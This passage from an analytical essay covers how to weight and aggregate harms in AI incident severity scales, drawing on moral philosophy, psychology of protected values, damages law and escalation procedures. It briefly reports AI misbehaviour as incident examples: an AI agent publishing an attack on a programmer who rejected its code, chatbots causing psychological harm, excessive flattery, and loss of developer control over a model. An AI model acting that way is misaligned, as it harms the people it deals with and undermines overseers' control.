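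The philosopher Robert Nozick defended this kind of reply in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal. Giving the arrest a higher weight would not satisfy him, because at any weight, adding up harms favours jailing one innocent person if that stops two others from being wrongly jailed, and a side constraint forbids it. He left open whether a constraint could give way to prevent a catastrophe. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, arguing that the government may not override a person's right just because the community as a whole would be better off.

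Both theories are about what people and governments may do, whereas a severity weight describes a harm that has already happened. Someone can accept everything Nozick says about constraints and still think that six months in jail wrongs an innocent person more than one night does. The objection is much stronger against an official using the totals to decide which violations to allow.

### Unrankable, unmeasurable or wrong to compare

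People who call an arrest and a broken leg "incommensurable" mean different things. Some mean that the two cannot be ranked, so neither is worse and they aren't equally bad. Others accept a ranking but deny that there is a common unit. "The arrest is worse" makes sense to them, but "the arrest is as bad as three broken legs" does not. Still others think it is wrong to make the comparison, whether or not it has an answer.

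If the harms have no ranking, even a paired comparison forces judges to invent an answer. If they have a ranking but no common unit, judges can still put them in order through paired comparisons, but an exchange rate from a person trade-off is meaningless. If comparing them is morally wrong, the people who care most about rights may refuse to take part.

Refusing to trade one harm against another is also different from finding them hard to compare. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* cites evidence that people find it hard to compare a higher risk of cancer with a lower risk of osteoporosis, yet often answer consistently. People with a moral objection are probably unwilling to trade rather than unable, and may even find the choice easy. Hanselmann and Tanner argue in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that treating a value as sacred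 can simplify a decision, because the person has already ruled out trading it. A quick refusal is therefore poor evidence that two harms are hard to compare.

### Chang's small-improvement argument

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such things "on a par". Giving each harm a single severity weight cannot express this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

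Her argument applies to two of the harm descriptions. Suppose a judge concludes, after careful thought, that the wrongful arrest is neither worse nor milder than the broken leg. Now suppose the leg is in a cast for one day less than the original two months, which makes the fracture slightly milder. If the arrest and the original fracture were equally bad, the arrest would have to be worse than the milder fracture. But one day less in a cast hardly seems enough to make the arrest worse. If the judge still thinks that it is not worse, the two original harms were not equally bad, so none of the three usual relations holds between them.

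Chang argues that when a judge can't say which of two things is better or worse, the reason isn't always ignorance of the right ranking. In her example, you might find that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea tastes better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. Nobody knows better than you how they taste to you, so you haven't missed a hidden fact. For less personal judgments, she describes a committee that studies two philosophers' work thoroughly and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She argues that the committee has positive evidence for that conclusion and is not merely unsure. A survey respondent who spends a minute on two short descriptions of harms has much weaker evidence than the committee, so ignorance remains a plausible explanation for a failure to rank them.

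If none of the three relations holds, the harms might be incomparable. Chang argues against this with a chain of small changes. Each step lengthens the recovery from the broken leg by one day, until the person never walks normally again. Most people would call that injury worse than the arrest, so the two are comparable. She holds that, in cases like this, a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. It follows that every injury in the chain, including the original broken leg, is comparable with the arrest.

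Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", as the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand relies on the vagueness of "heap". Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, a series of steps that each look harmless could lead from a comparable pair to an incomparable one.

A survey could test for the pattern Chang describes. Suppose judges split evenly between the arrest and the original fracture, and 95% call the original fracture worse than one that needs a day less in a cast. Thurstone's simplest model then predicts that 95% will call the arrest worse than the milder fracture. If the actual figure is close to 50%, parity would explain it. So would a correlation between judges' readings of the two fractures, which would make the model overstate the difference in their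 severity. The result would therefore not prove Chang right, but it would be a reason to publish a range for each weight and to leave two harms unranked when their ranges overlap.

### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

Psychologists have studied refusals to trade without settling whether people are right to refuse. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) use the term "protected value" for something that a person will not trade for any benefit, especially an economic one. They suggest that such values are rules about actions rather than judgments about outcomes. In five studies, resistance to trade-offs was associated with several attitudes that this theory predicts, including treating a small violation as no less wrong than a large one, becoming angry at the idea of trading, and denying that a trade was necessary.

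Lim and Baron found the same properties among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, using 20 values that included rights. The values people protected varied between the countries. Because the participants were university students who answered in English, the study provides little evidence about less educated people.

If protected values are rules about actions, the wording of a severity question should matter a great deal. Respondents may refuse less often when asked "Which was worse for the person it happened to?" than when asked "Would you allow one wrongful arrest to prevent five broken legs?", because only the second question asks them to approve a violation.

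Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, describe questions that people find offensive and not just confusing, such as how much money their children are worth. In one experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), students from political groups rated their outrage at ordinary purchases, such as food and a house, and at nine forbidden ones, such as buying the right to a jury trial and paying someone else to serve your jail sentence. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the forbidden ones. Libertarians reported little outrage at either kind.

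In another experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy named Johnny or on other hospital needs. Others read about a director with one liver and two dying boys. The table shows the average outrage at the director who had to choose between Johnny and the money.

| Director's decision | Decided quickly | Thought long and hard |
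|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spent the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

Even a director who saved the boy caused more outrage if he had taken a long time to decide. When the choice was between two boys, long deliberation reduced outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. Tetlock and colleagues explain the difference with the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that some commitments rule out certain comparisons, so that a person who works out the price of a friendship is no longer being a friend.

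This is a reason to compare rights violations with injuries rather than with money. A judge who weighs an arrest against a broken leg is more like the director with two patients than the director with a budget. But a respondent who sees liberty as sacred and a short-lived injury as an ordinary harm might still be offended by the comparison.

### How firmly people refuse

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven experiments on what makes people relax their refusals to trade. In the first, 50 students said whether each of 13 actions, such as buying clothes made by child workers, could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. They ruled out 57% of the actions. When an interviewer asked them to imagine exceptions, they could think of one for about half of the actions they had ruled out, but they changed only about 10% of their refusals.

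In a later experiment with a control group, refusals fell from 48% to 34% for the actions that participants had tried to find exceptions to, and stayed the same for the others. In a third experiment, the overall share of refusals barely changed, falling from 57% to 54%. Asking for exceptions evidently changes some people's minds, but many still refuse.

Lowering the probability of harm had a larger effect. Forty-nine people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause anything from stomach ache to the extinction of several species. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain, split by whether they had said the harm was unacceptable at any level.

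| Chance of the harm | Approval with no absolute objection | Approval despite an absolute objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

The last experiment covered ten harms, including illegal racial discrimination and refusing life-saving surgery to someone who can't pay. More than half the time, people who had called a harm unacceptable still accepted a 1 in 10 million chance of it happening once. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", and suggest measuring trades at low probabilities and extrapolating to higher ones.

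Extrapolating an exchange rate from the small risks people accept can mislead, because people may treat a tiny probability as zero, in which case accepting it reveals no exchange rate. Nozick's theory also has to allow some risks, since otherwise nobody could drive a car or run a police force. A person who accepts a 1 in 10 million risk of a wrongful arrest has not agreed that the arrest would be justified.

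Reframing can also soften refusals. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a forbidden trade when someone presents it as routine, or as a choice between two sacred values. But *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that in environmental scenarios, framing did not sway people with strong protected values but easily swayed those with few, which suggests that the people who refused trades had more stable opinions.

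### What to do with a refusal

Refusals were common in some of the health surveys, and a survey about rights might get more. Suppose 100 judges say how many broken legs would together be as bad as one wrongful arrest. Seventy answer two, and thirty say no number would be enough.

Dropping the thirty judges who gave no number makes the average two, but it excludes the people who take the arrest most seriously. Treating their answers as infinity makes the average infinite, whatever the other seventy said. Baron and Leshner point out that even one such answer would do this. If a large number replaces infinity, the average depends on which number the researcher picks. It is about 301 with a cap of 1,000 legs and about 300,000 with a cap of a million. The median is two under any of these rules, but it would stop working if more than half the judges refused.

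Infinite values also make it hard to compare one person's answers with each other. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note that people with protected values act as if those values had infinite utility, and doubt that the idea is coherent. If one wrongful arrest were infinitely bad, a thousand would be no worse, and nobody could rank an arrest against another infinitely bad harm, such as death.

Researchers would do better to ask refusers why they refused. Otherwise, a survey could record two people as "refused" when one thinks no number of broken legs could match an arrest and the other thinks no number of arrests could match a broken leg. Researchers could offer refusers a reworded question once, without pressing them to change their minds, and then list the remaining refusals by reason.

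### Damages, balancing and budgets

Defenders of a common scale can point out that courts already compare rights violations with other harms when they award damages. In 1997 the English Court of Appeal suggested about £500 for the first hour of wrongful imprisonment and about £3,000 for the first 24 hours. Judges can therefore grade violations of the same right, and they think the first hour is worse than the average hour after it.

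However, damages compensate for a violation but don't make it permissible. The police can't lawfully jail an innocent person by paying £3,000 in advance. Courts also differ on how much to award for the violation itself. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that pupils whose school had suspended them without a proper hearing could recover no more than one dollar unless they proved actual injury.

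The amounts may also be partly arbitrary. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, argue that people have neither a principle nor an intuition for turning moral judgments into dollars, so different people choose very different sums. They also find that people who see a case alone compare it mainly with others of the same kind, so the results can look sensible within each category but arbitrary across categories. A court has to name a figure even if no common unit exists, so damages awards don't prove that there is one.

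Judges also weigh rights against each other. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy described this by grading interference with a right as light, moderate or serious. In a case he discusses, a satirical magazine called a disabled reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered an order to pay damages a serious interference with the magazine's freedom of expression. It found that the first insult interfered less seriously with the officer's rights, so the magazine did not have to pay for it. The court found the second insult a serious violation and upheld the damages for it.

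This is good evidence that people can compare violations of different rights, but only roughly. Alexy illustrated the grades with the numbers 1, 2 and 4. When one interest opposes another, any increasing numbers give the same result. But if two moderate interests opposed a serious one, they would tie with it under Alexy's numbers (2 + 2 = 4) and outweigh it if the grades were 1, 2 and 3. The result of adding grades therefore depends on the numbers chosen, as it does with the severity levels for AI incidents.

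Another reply is that an agency that spends its last $1 million on safer robots instead of audits of face recognition has traded one harm against another, even if nobody wrote down an exchange rate. This is hard to dispute when the agency is choosing which violations by others to prevent, because refusing to choose would leave the money unspent. The argument is much weaker when the government would commit the violation itself. Nozick's constraint forbids the police to jail an innocent person, but it doesn't settle how an agency should divide its money between preventing wrongful arrests and preventing fractures.

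### Scale, scope and irremediability

The main working alternative to a common unit comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should judge the severity of a human rights impact by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its irremediability (how far those affected cannot be restored to their earlier situation or its equivalent). A company that can't address every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make irremediable.

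The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights, has adapted these factors for AI in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). This is voluntary guidance for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It adds probability as a separate factor and counts an impact's duration as part of its scope. Assessors using it also consider whether some groups would suffer more from the same impact or find it harder to recover.

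For the wrongful arrest in the harm descriptions, an assessor would record a night in jail and three months of fear under scale, and one person under scope. Under irremediability, the assessor would note that the prosecutor has dropped the charges but nobody can undo the night in jail and, for the stopped benefits, that the office has repaid the money but can't undo the skipped meals. These notes would help someone decide how to respond to either case, but they don't establish which harm is worse.

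The Council of Europe does not supply a formula for combining the factors, but it suggests that users might want one and mentions calculations, risk matrices and rules as possibilities. This flexibility avoids false precision, but two teams could both follow the guidance and rank the same impacts differently. Someone also still has to make the hardest comparison when rating "scale", such as whether a night in jail is graver than a broken leg.

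HUDERIA also includes something like a side constraint. Early in the process, assessors ask whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks and whether its use is incompatible with respect for human rights. If they decide against the system on human rights grounds, they can stop there, whatever its benefits.

### One number, a profile or a separate list

A severity scale for AI incidents could treat rights violations in several ways. The table shows what each would mean for an official with one investigator and two cases. Trudy Perez's lawyers report that she has a fractured spine, and police wrongly jailed Robert Dillon.

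| Design | What the official would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Investigate the case with the higher severity weight | Readers can't see how much of the weight reflects the wrong |
| Profile of scores | Compare the cases on injury, distress, rights and irremediability, then decide | Often gives no ranking |
| Separate list | Investigate Dillon's arrest if such arrests are on the list, and score everything else | Someone has to decide what goes on the list |

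A single number is the easiest to use and add up, but it hides what an estimate leaves out. For example, the British estimate rated a case of slavery with 388 rapes less than 1% worse than one with no rapes.

A profile keeps such differences visible. Without weights, it can rank one harm above another only if the first is worse on at least one score and at least as bad on the rest. This rarely happens when there are many scores. If the scores were unrelated and never tied, one harm would be worse on every score in a quarter of pairs with three scores, and in an eighth with four. Real scores tend to rise together, so the true shares would be higher, but Perez and Dillon are the sort of pair that a profile can't rank. The official would still have to choose, and a colleague might choose differently.

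The separate list has a precedent in the escalation rules that Gomez and colleagues tested. Most incidents in their framework must reach a certain severity to trigger escalation, but a few types trigger it at once, even if nobody has been harmed yet. These include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the loss of a developer's control over a model. Gomez and colleagues took the idea from international health rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They argue that waiting for proof of harm could be disastrous. The reason for listing rights violations separately would be that certain wrongs deserve an investigation regardless of what other cases the official has.

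Listing a violation risks ranking it above every unlisted harm. If the list includes every wrongful arrest, ten minutes in handcuffs takes priority over a thousand fractured spines. Restricting the list to arrests that last overnight would avoid that result, but an extra hour in a cell could then matter more than any injury if it made the arrest long enough to be listed. And if the official has two listed cases and one investigator, the list doesn't help in choosing between them.

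These problems shrink if the list guarantees a minimum response instead of the top rank. Every jailing based on an uncorroborated face match could get an independent review within a fixed time, with the remaining investigators assigned by severity weight. Dillon would get his review even if the public rated a fractured spine ten times worse than his arrest, and Perez would not wait behind every brief wrongful stop.

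## From harm to one person to the severity of an incident

Trudy Perez and Robert Dillon were each the only victim in their case. When an incident harms many people, or harms one person in several ways, someone has to combine the separate weights into a figure for the whole incident. The simplest way is to multiply and add:

severity of incident = (people with harm 1 × weight of harm 1) + (people with harm 2 × weight of harm 2) + …

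Because a death weighs 1, the total is in death-equivalents. If a chatbot caused one death and four psychotic episodes, the weight of 0.05 from the person trade-off example would give a total of 1 + (4 × 0.05) = 1.2.

A rater using disability weights also has to multiply by the duration in years. If 200 people have a condition with a weight of 0.1 for six months, the burden is 200 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 DALYs. Severity weights already include duration, so multiplying the psychotic episode's weight by the half-year it takes the person to return to work would wrongly halve the result.

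### Counting the same harm twice

The description of the wrongful arrest includes three months of fear. If the arrest has a weight of 0.02 and a rater adds 0.01 for anxiety, the rater counts the fear twice, because the judges who set the weight had already read about it. Likewise, if judges imagined two bereaved children when they read the description of a death, a rater who adds a separate entry for the children's grief counts that grief twice.

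A rater should therefore add a weight only for what the description leaves out. Angela Lipps says she still has panic attacks after spending six months in jail. If the description of a six-month jailing already covered fear during that time, only the later panic attacks would need an added weight. Judges could also compare two versions of the whole harm, one with lasting panic attacks and one without. The difference between the two weights would be the amount the attacks add.

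Leaving out harms to avoid double counting can lead to undercounting, as in the British estimate that rated slavery with 388 rapes as hardly worse than slavery with none.

### The sum, the worst harm and the profile

Suppose an app produces sexualised deepfakes of 300 people, each like the one in the harm descriptions, and a driverless car kills one person. With the invented weight of 0.01 deaths per deepfake, the app incident totals 300 × 0.01 = 3 death-equivalents and ranks above the car incident. A rule that ranks incidents by the highest harm level reached puts the death first, even with 300,000 deepfakes. On scales whose levels include head counts, such as the MIT scale, more victims can raise an incident's level, but only when their number crosses a threshold.

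A profile records how many people suffered each harm, without weighting the harms. It can't rank these two incidents, but it can rank some other pairs if people agree on which harms are worse, for example that death is worse than a psychotic episode, which is worse than a deepfake.

| Harm | Incident P | Incident Q |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 0 |
| Psychotic episodes | 2 | 3 |
| Deepfakes | 40 | 35 |

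Q has more psychotic episodes, so neither incident is worse on every line. But P killed one person, harmed three (including the one who died) at least as badly as a psychotic episode, and harmed 43 at least as badly as a deepfake. The figures for Q are 0, 3 and 38. Each of P's figures is at least as high as Q's, so P's total will be higher under any weights that keep the harms in that order. An agency could apply this test first and argue about exchange rates only for the pairs that the test can't rank.

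### Whether enough small harms outweigh a death

The case for adding up harms across victims starts from the idea that each victim matters equally. The three-hundredth victim of a deepfake suffers as much as the first, so it is hard to see why that person's harm should add nothing to the total. An online essay, *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues that people who refuse to add such harms don't value each person's wellbeing for its own sake.

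Another argument for adding comes from the risks people would accept. Suppose each of the 300 people would accept up to a 1% risk of death to avoid the deepfake. If someone offered them a 1 in 300 risk of death in place of the deepfake, all of them would take it, and on average one would die. Anyone who considers one death worse than 300 deepfakes would have to say this exchange made things worse, although everyone involved wanted it.

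The main difficulty with adding up harms is that enough tiny harms can outweigh a death. If a one-day headache weighed a millionth as much as a death, two million headaches would count as worse than killing a young adult. Large numbers also magnify any mistake in the weight or the count. If each fake image weighed 0.01 as much as a death, the 6,700 an hour that Grok produced at its peak would count as 67 deaths an hour. But one person may appear in many images, and the 0.01 is for a deepfake that 30 acquaintances saw. If nobody the victim knows ever sees the image, the harm is different and needs its own weight.

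The rival view is limited aggregation, which allows lesser harms to add up against a death only if each is grave enough on its own. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a version called "Aggregate Relevant Claims". To decide which harms are grave enough, *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) asks whether a person could permissibly save themselves from the lesser harm rather than save a stranger's life. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend their own money on preventing it rather than on saving a stranger, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. No number of headaches can, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

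Many people share these intuitions. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64% said enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Only 4% said both could. Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably doesn't represent even philosophers. Better-known evidence comes from Oregon, where the public was outraged when officials ranked treatments for a public health programme by cost-effectiveness in 1990 and put capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis.

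The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that health systems everywhere spend money on minor ailments when it could save lives, and that few people protest. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes turn into serious ones, and that citizens may be willing to pay more for a system that treats both.

By Voorhoeve's test, the deepfake probably isn't grave enough to count against a death, so the fatal crash would rank first no matter how many deepfakes there were. The result for the psychotic episode is less clear, because people would disagree about whether it is permissible to spare oneself three weeks in a psychiatric hospital and six months off work instead of saving a stranger.

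The main difficulty for limited aggregation is that the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. In an example that Voorhoeve discusses, a billion severed fingers outweigh 1,000 cases of paraplegia, and 1,000 cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, but no number of severed fingers outweighs a death. An official who can prevent either the paraplegia or the lost fingers should save the fingers. If the official learns that they could instead save a dying person, they should switch to preventing the paraplegia, even though they still won't save the dying person.

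Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. You may keep your spare room empty instead of hosting an asylum seeker. If you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker, who needs it more. The promise changes what you ought to do even though you don't host the friend. This is a reasonable defence of the choices, but it doesn't help someone building a severity scale, because no three numbers can put the fingers above the paraplegia, the paraplegia above the death and the death above the fingers.

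Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* discusses a further objection by Joe Horton. On some versions of the view, two groups of claims can each win a separate comparison but lose when combined. The example below applies this to two companies. It assumes that psychotic episodes count against a death, and that deepfakes count against psychotic episodes but not against a death.

| Period | Company A | Company B | Worse record |
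|---|---|---|---|
| March | 21 psychotic episodes (1.05) | 1 death (1.00) | A |
| April | 100 deepfakes (1.00) | 19 psychotic episodes (0.95) | A |
| Both months | 21 episodes, with the deepfakes left out (1.05) | 1 death and 19 episodes (1.95) | B |

Company A ranks as more harmful in each month, but company B ranks as more harmful over the two months together. Simple addition avoids this reversal, because A's total of 2.05 is higher than B's 1.95. Hart denies that Horton's objection is fatal. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, answers a related objection about series of decisions by rejecting the principles that connect one decision to the next. A person making decisions might be able to do without those principles, but anyone who publishes both monthly and yearly figures in an incident database would have to explain the reversal to readers.

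Voorhoeve's principle is about whom to help, though, and someone can accept it and still believe that 300 deepfakes do more total harm than one death. It therefore seems better to add up all the harms on the severity scale and publish the number of people at each weight. An official who thinks small harms should never outweigh a death can then leave those harms out when deciding what to prevent.

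### Ten incidents and an escalation procedure

In practice, the procedures for AI incidents don't add anything up. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the stress test mentioned earlier. To decide whether an incident needs an international response, its procedure checks whether AI contributed to the incident, whether the incident is in scope, whether it triggers escalation at once and whether it belongs to a wider pattern. A harm at level 4 or 5 in any single category then leads to escalation. Incidents below that level can still qualify if the harm crosses borders or can't be reversed, and a near miss can lead to an alert.

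| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored espionage using Anthropic's Claude Code; the Grok deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent's published attack on a programmer who had rejected its code |
| No action | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed link to AI; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

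These results don't follow severity. Gomez and colleagues estimated that the military targeting systems would rate 5, higher than anything else on the list, but the procedure excludes military uses. The Grok deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots had 3s in several categories but no 4, and qualified only because the harm crossed borders. The same harm within one country would not have qualified under the severity question. Gomez and colleagues call that question "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm.

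The procedure's designers are also inconsistent in their own ratings. In the detailed results, they rate the chatbot harm 4 overall, citing deaths and hospitalisations, but in the main discussion they write that it didn't reach 4 in any category. They rate the deepfakes 3 overall in the detailed results, but elsewhere they put millions of such images at 4 or 5. If the designers can't settle on a level, other raters will probably struggle to do so too.

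Counting several 3s as a 4 risks counting one harm more than once. A single deepfake, for example, can score a 3 as malicious content, as a privacy violation and as a rights violation. Severity weights avoid this problem because judges weigh everything that happened to one victim together, and the rater then multiplies that weight by the number of victims.

### Clusters and harms without a beginning

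Gomez and colleagues also want raters to assess the severity of related incidents as a group, since many small incidents can have one cause. They group incidents that involve the same model or dataset within about 30 days, the same kind of use or user within about 60 days, or the same behaviour in different models, such as excessive flattery, within about 90 days.

The choice of time window can decide the outcome. Investigators linked parts of the Russian influence campaign months or years after they happened, when the windows had closed, and the procedure cannot reopen them. An additive scale is less sensitive to this, because 300 deepfakes total 3 whether a database lists them as one incident or 300. Grouping would still affect a list of the worst incidents, since a 90-day cluster will usually outrank the same activity split into three one-month clusters.

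Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions" and give psychological harm from chatbots as the main example. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because people use ChatGPT worldwide, a rule that escalates any harm that crosses borders would keep this one permanently escalated.

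Gomez and colleagues propose a method used by banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. Regulators would likewise respond to an abnormal rise in harm. For now, each developer in effect sets its own tolerance and measures something different from the others. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations looked for signs that its chatbot was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

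Watching for a rise is sensible, but it would miss a harm that stays at a terrible level. Severity weights could help measure how much harm occurs each month, provided the count includes only harm that chatbots cause. Multiplying OpenAI's figure of 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis by the 0.05 weight for a psychotic episode would give 28,000 death-equivalents a week. That result is absurd because a possible sign of psychosis is not an episode, and many of those users would have been unwell anyway. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing the rate of harm among people with a certain pattern of use to a baseline rate, which would at least address the second problem.

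### Adjusting for vulnerable victims

According to Gomez and colleagues, nearly 10% of the Grok content that the research group AI Forensics recovered depicted minors in sexual activities, but this did not change the severity rating. They argue that a rating should go up when the victims are children or otherwise vulnerable. They add that developers already estimate users' ages and flag signs of mental illness, and could use this information to rate incidents.

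The information would be of limited use for deepfakes because it describes account holders, and a child in a fake image may never have used the product.

Why a child's case should be rated higher also matters. The harm may be more severe because a child suffers more, or for longer, from the same image. Researchers could study whether this is so by having judges compare a description of a 14-year-old victim with one of a 40-year-old. Someone might instead think that equal harm to a child deserves a stronger response, but building that view about priority into the weight would hide it. Applying both a higher weight and a vulnerability adjustment could count the same concern twice, as could adjusting a rating on the current MIT tracker, which already has a separate category for child sexual exploitation and abuse.

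### Methods that use only the order of severity

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) tried to set priorities without unit weights. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation recorded a type of harm and a group of people it affected. The researchers ranked nine of these groups by severity, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. They then gave each type of harm a score between 0 and 1, called AIH, which rises when more of its annotations concern high-ranked groups.

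They define AIH as the area under a curve, but the formula simplifies to

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of ranks

Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of 8.2 out of 9. Physical and psychological harm both scored 0.73, and financial harm scored lowest at 0.51.

Averaging the ranks treats all the steps between groups as equal, the same assumption that made the mean severities in the Delphi study unreliable. Vei and colleagues say that the score depends only on the order of the groups, but this is true only in the sense that any other numbers a user might assign to the groups don't affect it.

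A bigger problem is that the ranks show who was harmed and not how badly. Vei and colleagues rank the government above vulnerable groups, so a leak that embarrasses a ministry would raise the score more than a serious injury to a disabled child. They describe the ranking as illustrative and let users choose another. Up to five random swaps between neighbouring groups hardly changed the results, but between the most and least favourable rankings, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86.

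Giudici and colleagues used the MIT tracker's own severity ratings, which run from 0 to 5, so they did not have to rank groups of people. Each category of harm has three ratings, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the reports. To analyse the three ratings together, they used a Lorenz zonoid, a many-dimensional version of the curve economists use to show income inequality. For each category, they took every selection of the five positive levels, 32 in all, and plotted the share of levels in the selection against its share of the incidents for each kind of rating. The more the incidents cluster at a few levels, the larger the solid these points enclose.

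The table compares one of their zonoid-based indices with their AIH scores for direct harm. The average ratings follow from the AIH formula.

| Category | AIH, direct harm | Average direct rating | Zonoid volume index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.499 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 1.40 | 0.525 |
| Physical harm | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.626 |
| Environmental harm | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.658 |

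The volume index ranks the ten categories in exactly the reverse order of the AIH. Most incidents are rated 1, so a category with more incidents at higher levels has both a higher average and a more even spread. The index does not depend on the order of the levels, so swapping the numbers of incidents at levels 1 and 5 would leave it unchanged. Giudici and colleagues recommend using the two measures together, but someone setting priorities would still have to decide which to follow.

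Both methods score whole categories and take the ratings of incidents or groups as given. An official could learn from them that malicious content has a higher average rating than physical harm, but not whether 300 deepfakes are worse than one fatal crash.

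## Catastrophic and irreversible harms

An official can add up weights to judge whether 300 deepfakes are worse than one fatal crash, provided the weights come from comparisons that raters can picture. The experts in the Delphi study also had to rate outcomes that would kill millions of people or end democracy worldwide. The methods for eliciting weights weren't designed for such outcomes, and they fail for different reasons.

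### Where the methods run out

Paired comparisons estimate how far apart two harms are in severity from how often judges disagree about which is worse. Nobody will dispute that a million deaths are worse than a thousand, so the votes show only that the gap is large. For milder harms, researchers can measure such a gap by adding a harm in between, as complete paralysis might sit between a broken leg and death. This doesn't work for death tolls, because judges only have to see which number is larger, and will be just as unanimous that 2,000 deaths are worse than 1,000.

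Judges would disagree about which outcome is worse if the outcomes differed in kind, such as 10,000 deaths and a permanent dictatorship in a country of 10 million people. Researchers could vary the number of deaths until half the judges judged each outcome worse. This would give them an exchange rate based on a trade-off rather than on distances on a scale.

A person trade-off can't match the largest catastrophes with a much less severe harm, because there aren't enough people. By the earlier calculation, one death is as bad as about 2,700 broken legs, so 10 million deaths would equal 27 billion broken legs. Only about 8 billion people are alive, and breaking a leg of every one of them would equal about 3 million deaths. Researchers can use a more serious harm than a broken leg, but judges then have to compare two outcomes that they can't picture.

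The worst outcome in the standard gamble is the respondent's own death. Someone who considers only their own life loses as much in a fatal car crash as in the extinction of humanity. Researchers could instead ask what risk of extinction a society should accept to prevent a smaller loss. If only the number of deaths matters, preventing 1,000 certain deaths justifies at most a 1 in 8 million risk of killing everyone. Few people can distinguish that risk from 1 in 80,000, but confusing the two changes the answer by a factor of 100.

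The cap on weights is a problem even when nobody dies. If the harm to each person weighs at most 1, an incident's total can't exceed the number of people it harms. Suppose a coup permanently ends elections in a country of 10 million. A rater can enter a weight for each citizen's lost freedom, but has nowhere to enter the loss of the courts, the press and any peaceful way to remove the rulers. Someone who thinks institutions matter only through their effects on people could reply that the weights already cover this, but that would be true only if the rater had predicted how the regime will treat people who aren't born yet.

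### The top level of the Delphi scale

Level 5, the top level for physical harm in MIT FutureTech's rubric, starts just above 1 million deaths, so it covers everything up to the death of all 8 billion people, a factor of 8,000. Level 4 is about as wide, but an outcome too large for it is rated level 5, and the rubric has no level above that.

Suppose one risk has a 10% chance of killing a million people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people. The first catastrophe is 100 times more likely, but its expected death toll is 100,000, compared with 8 million for the second.

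The experts surveyed may have understood "catastrophe" differently. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, they gave both environmental harm and weapons and cyberattacks a 12% chance of catastrophe. One expert was concerned about the environment because large models would keep consuming energy and putting pressure on resources. Few people would expect that to kill billions, whereas an engineered pandemic might. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level. They also found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and some of that disagreement may have been about what the word covers.

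The width of the top severity level matters less if the aim is only to decide whether a risk is tolerable. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. That could be true whether the catastrophe killed 2 million people or 2 billion, but someone dividing a budget between two intolerable risks would need to know how many people each could kill.

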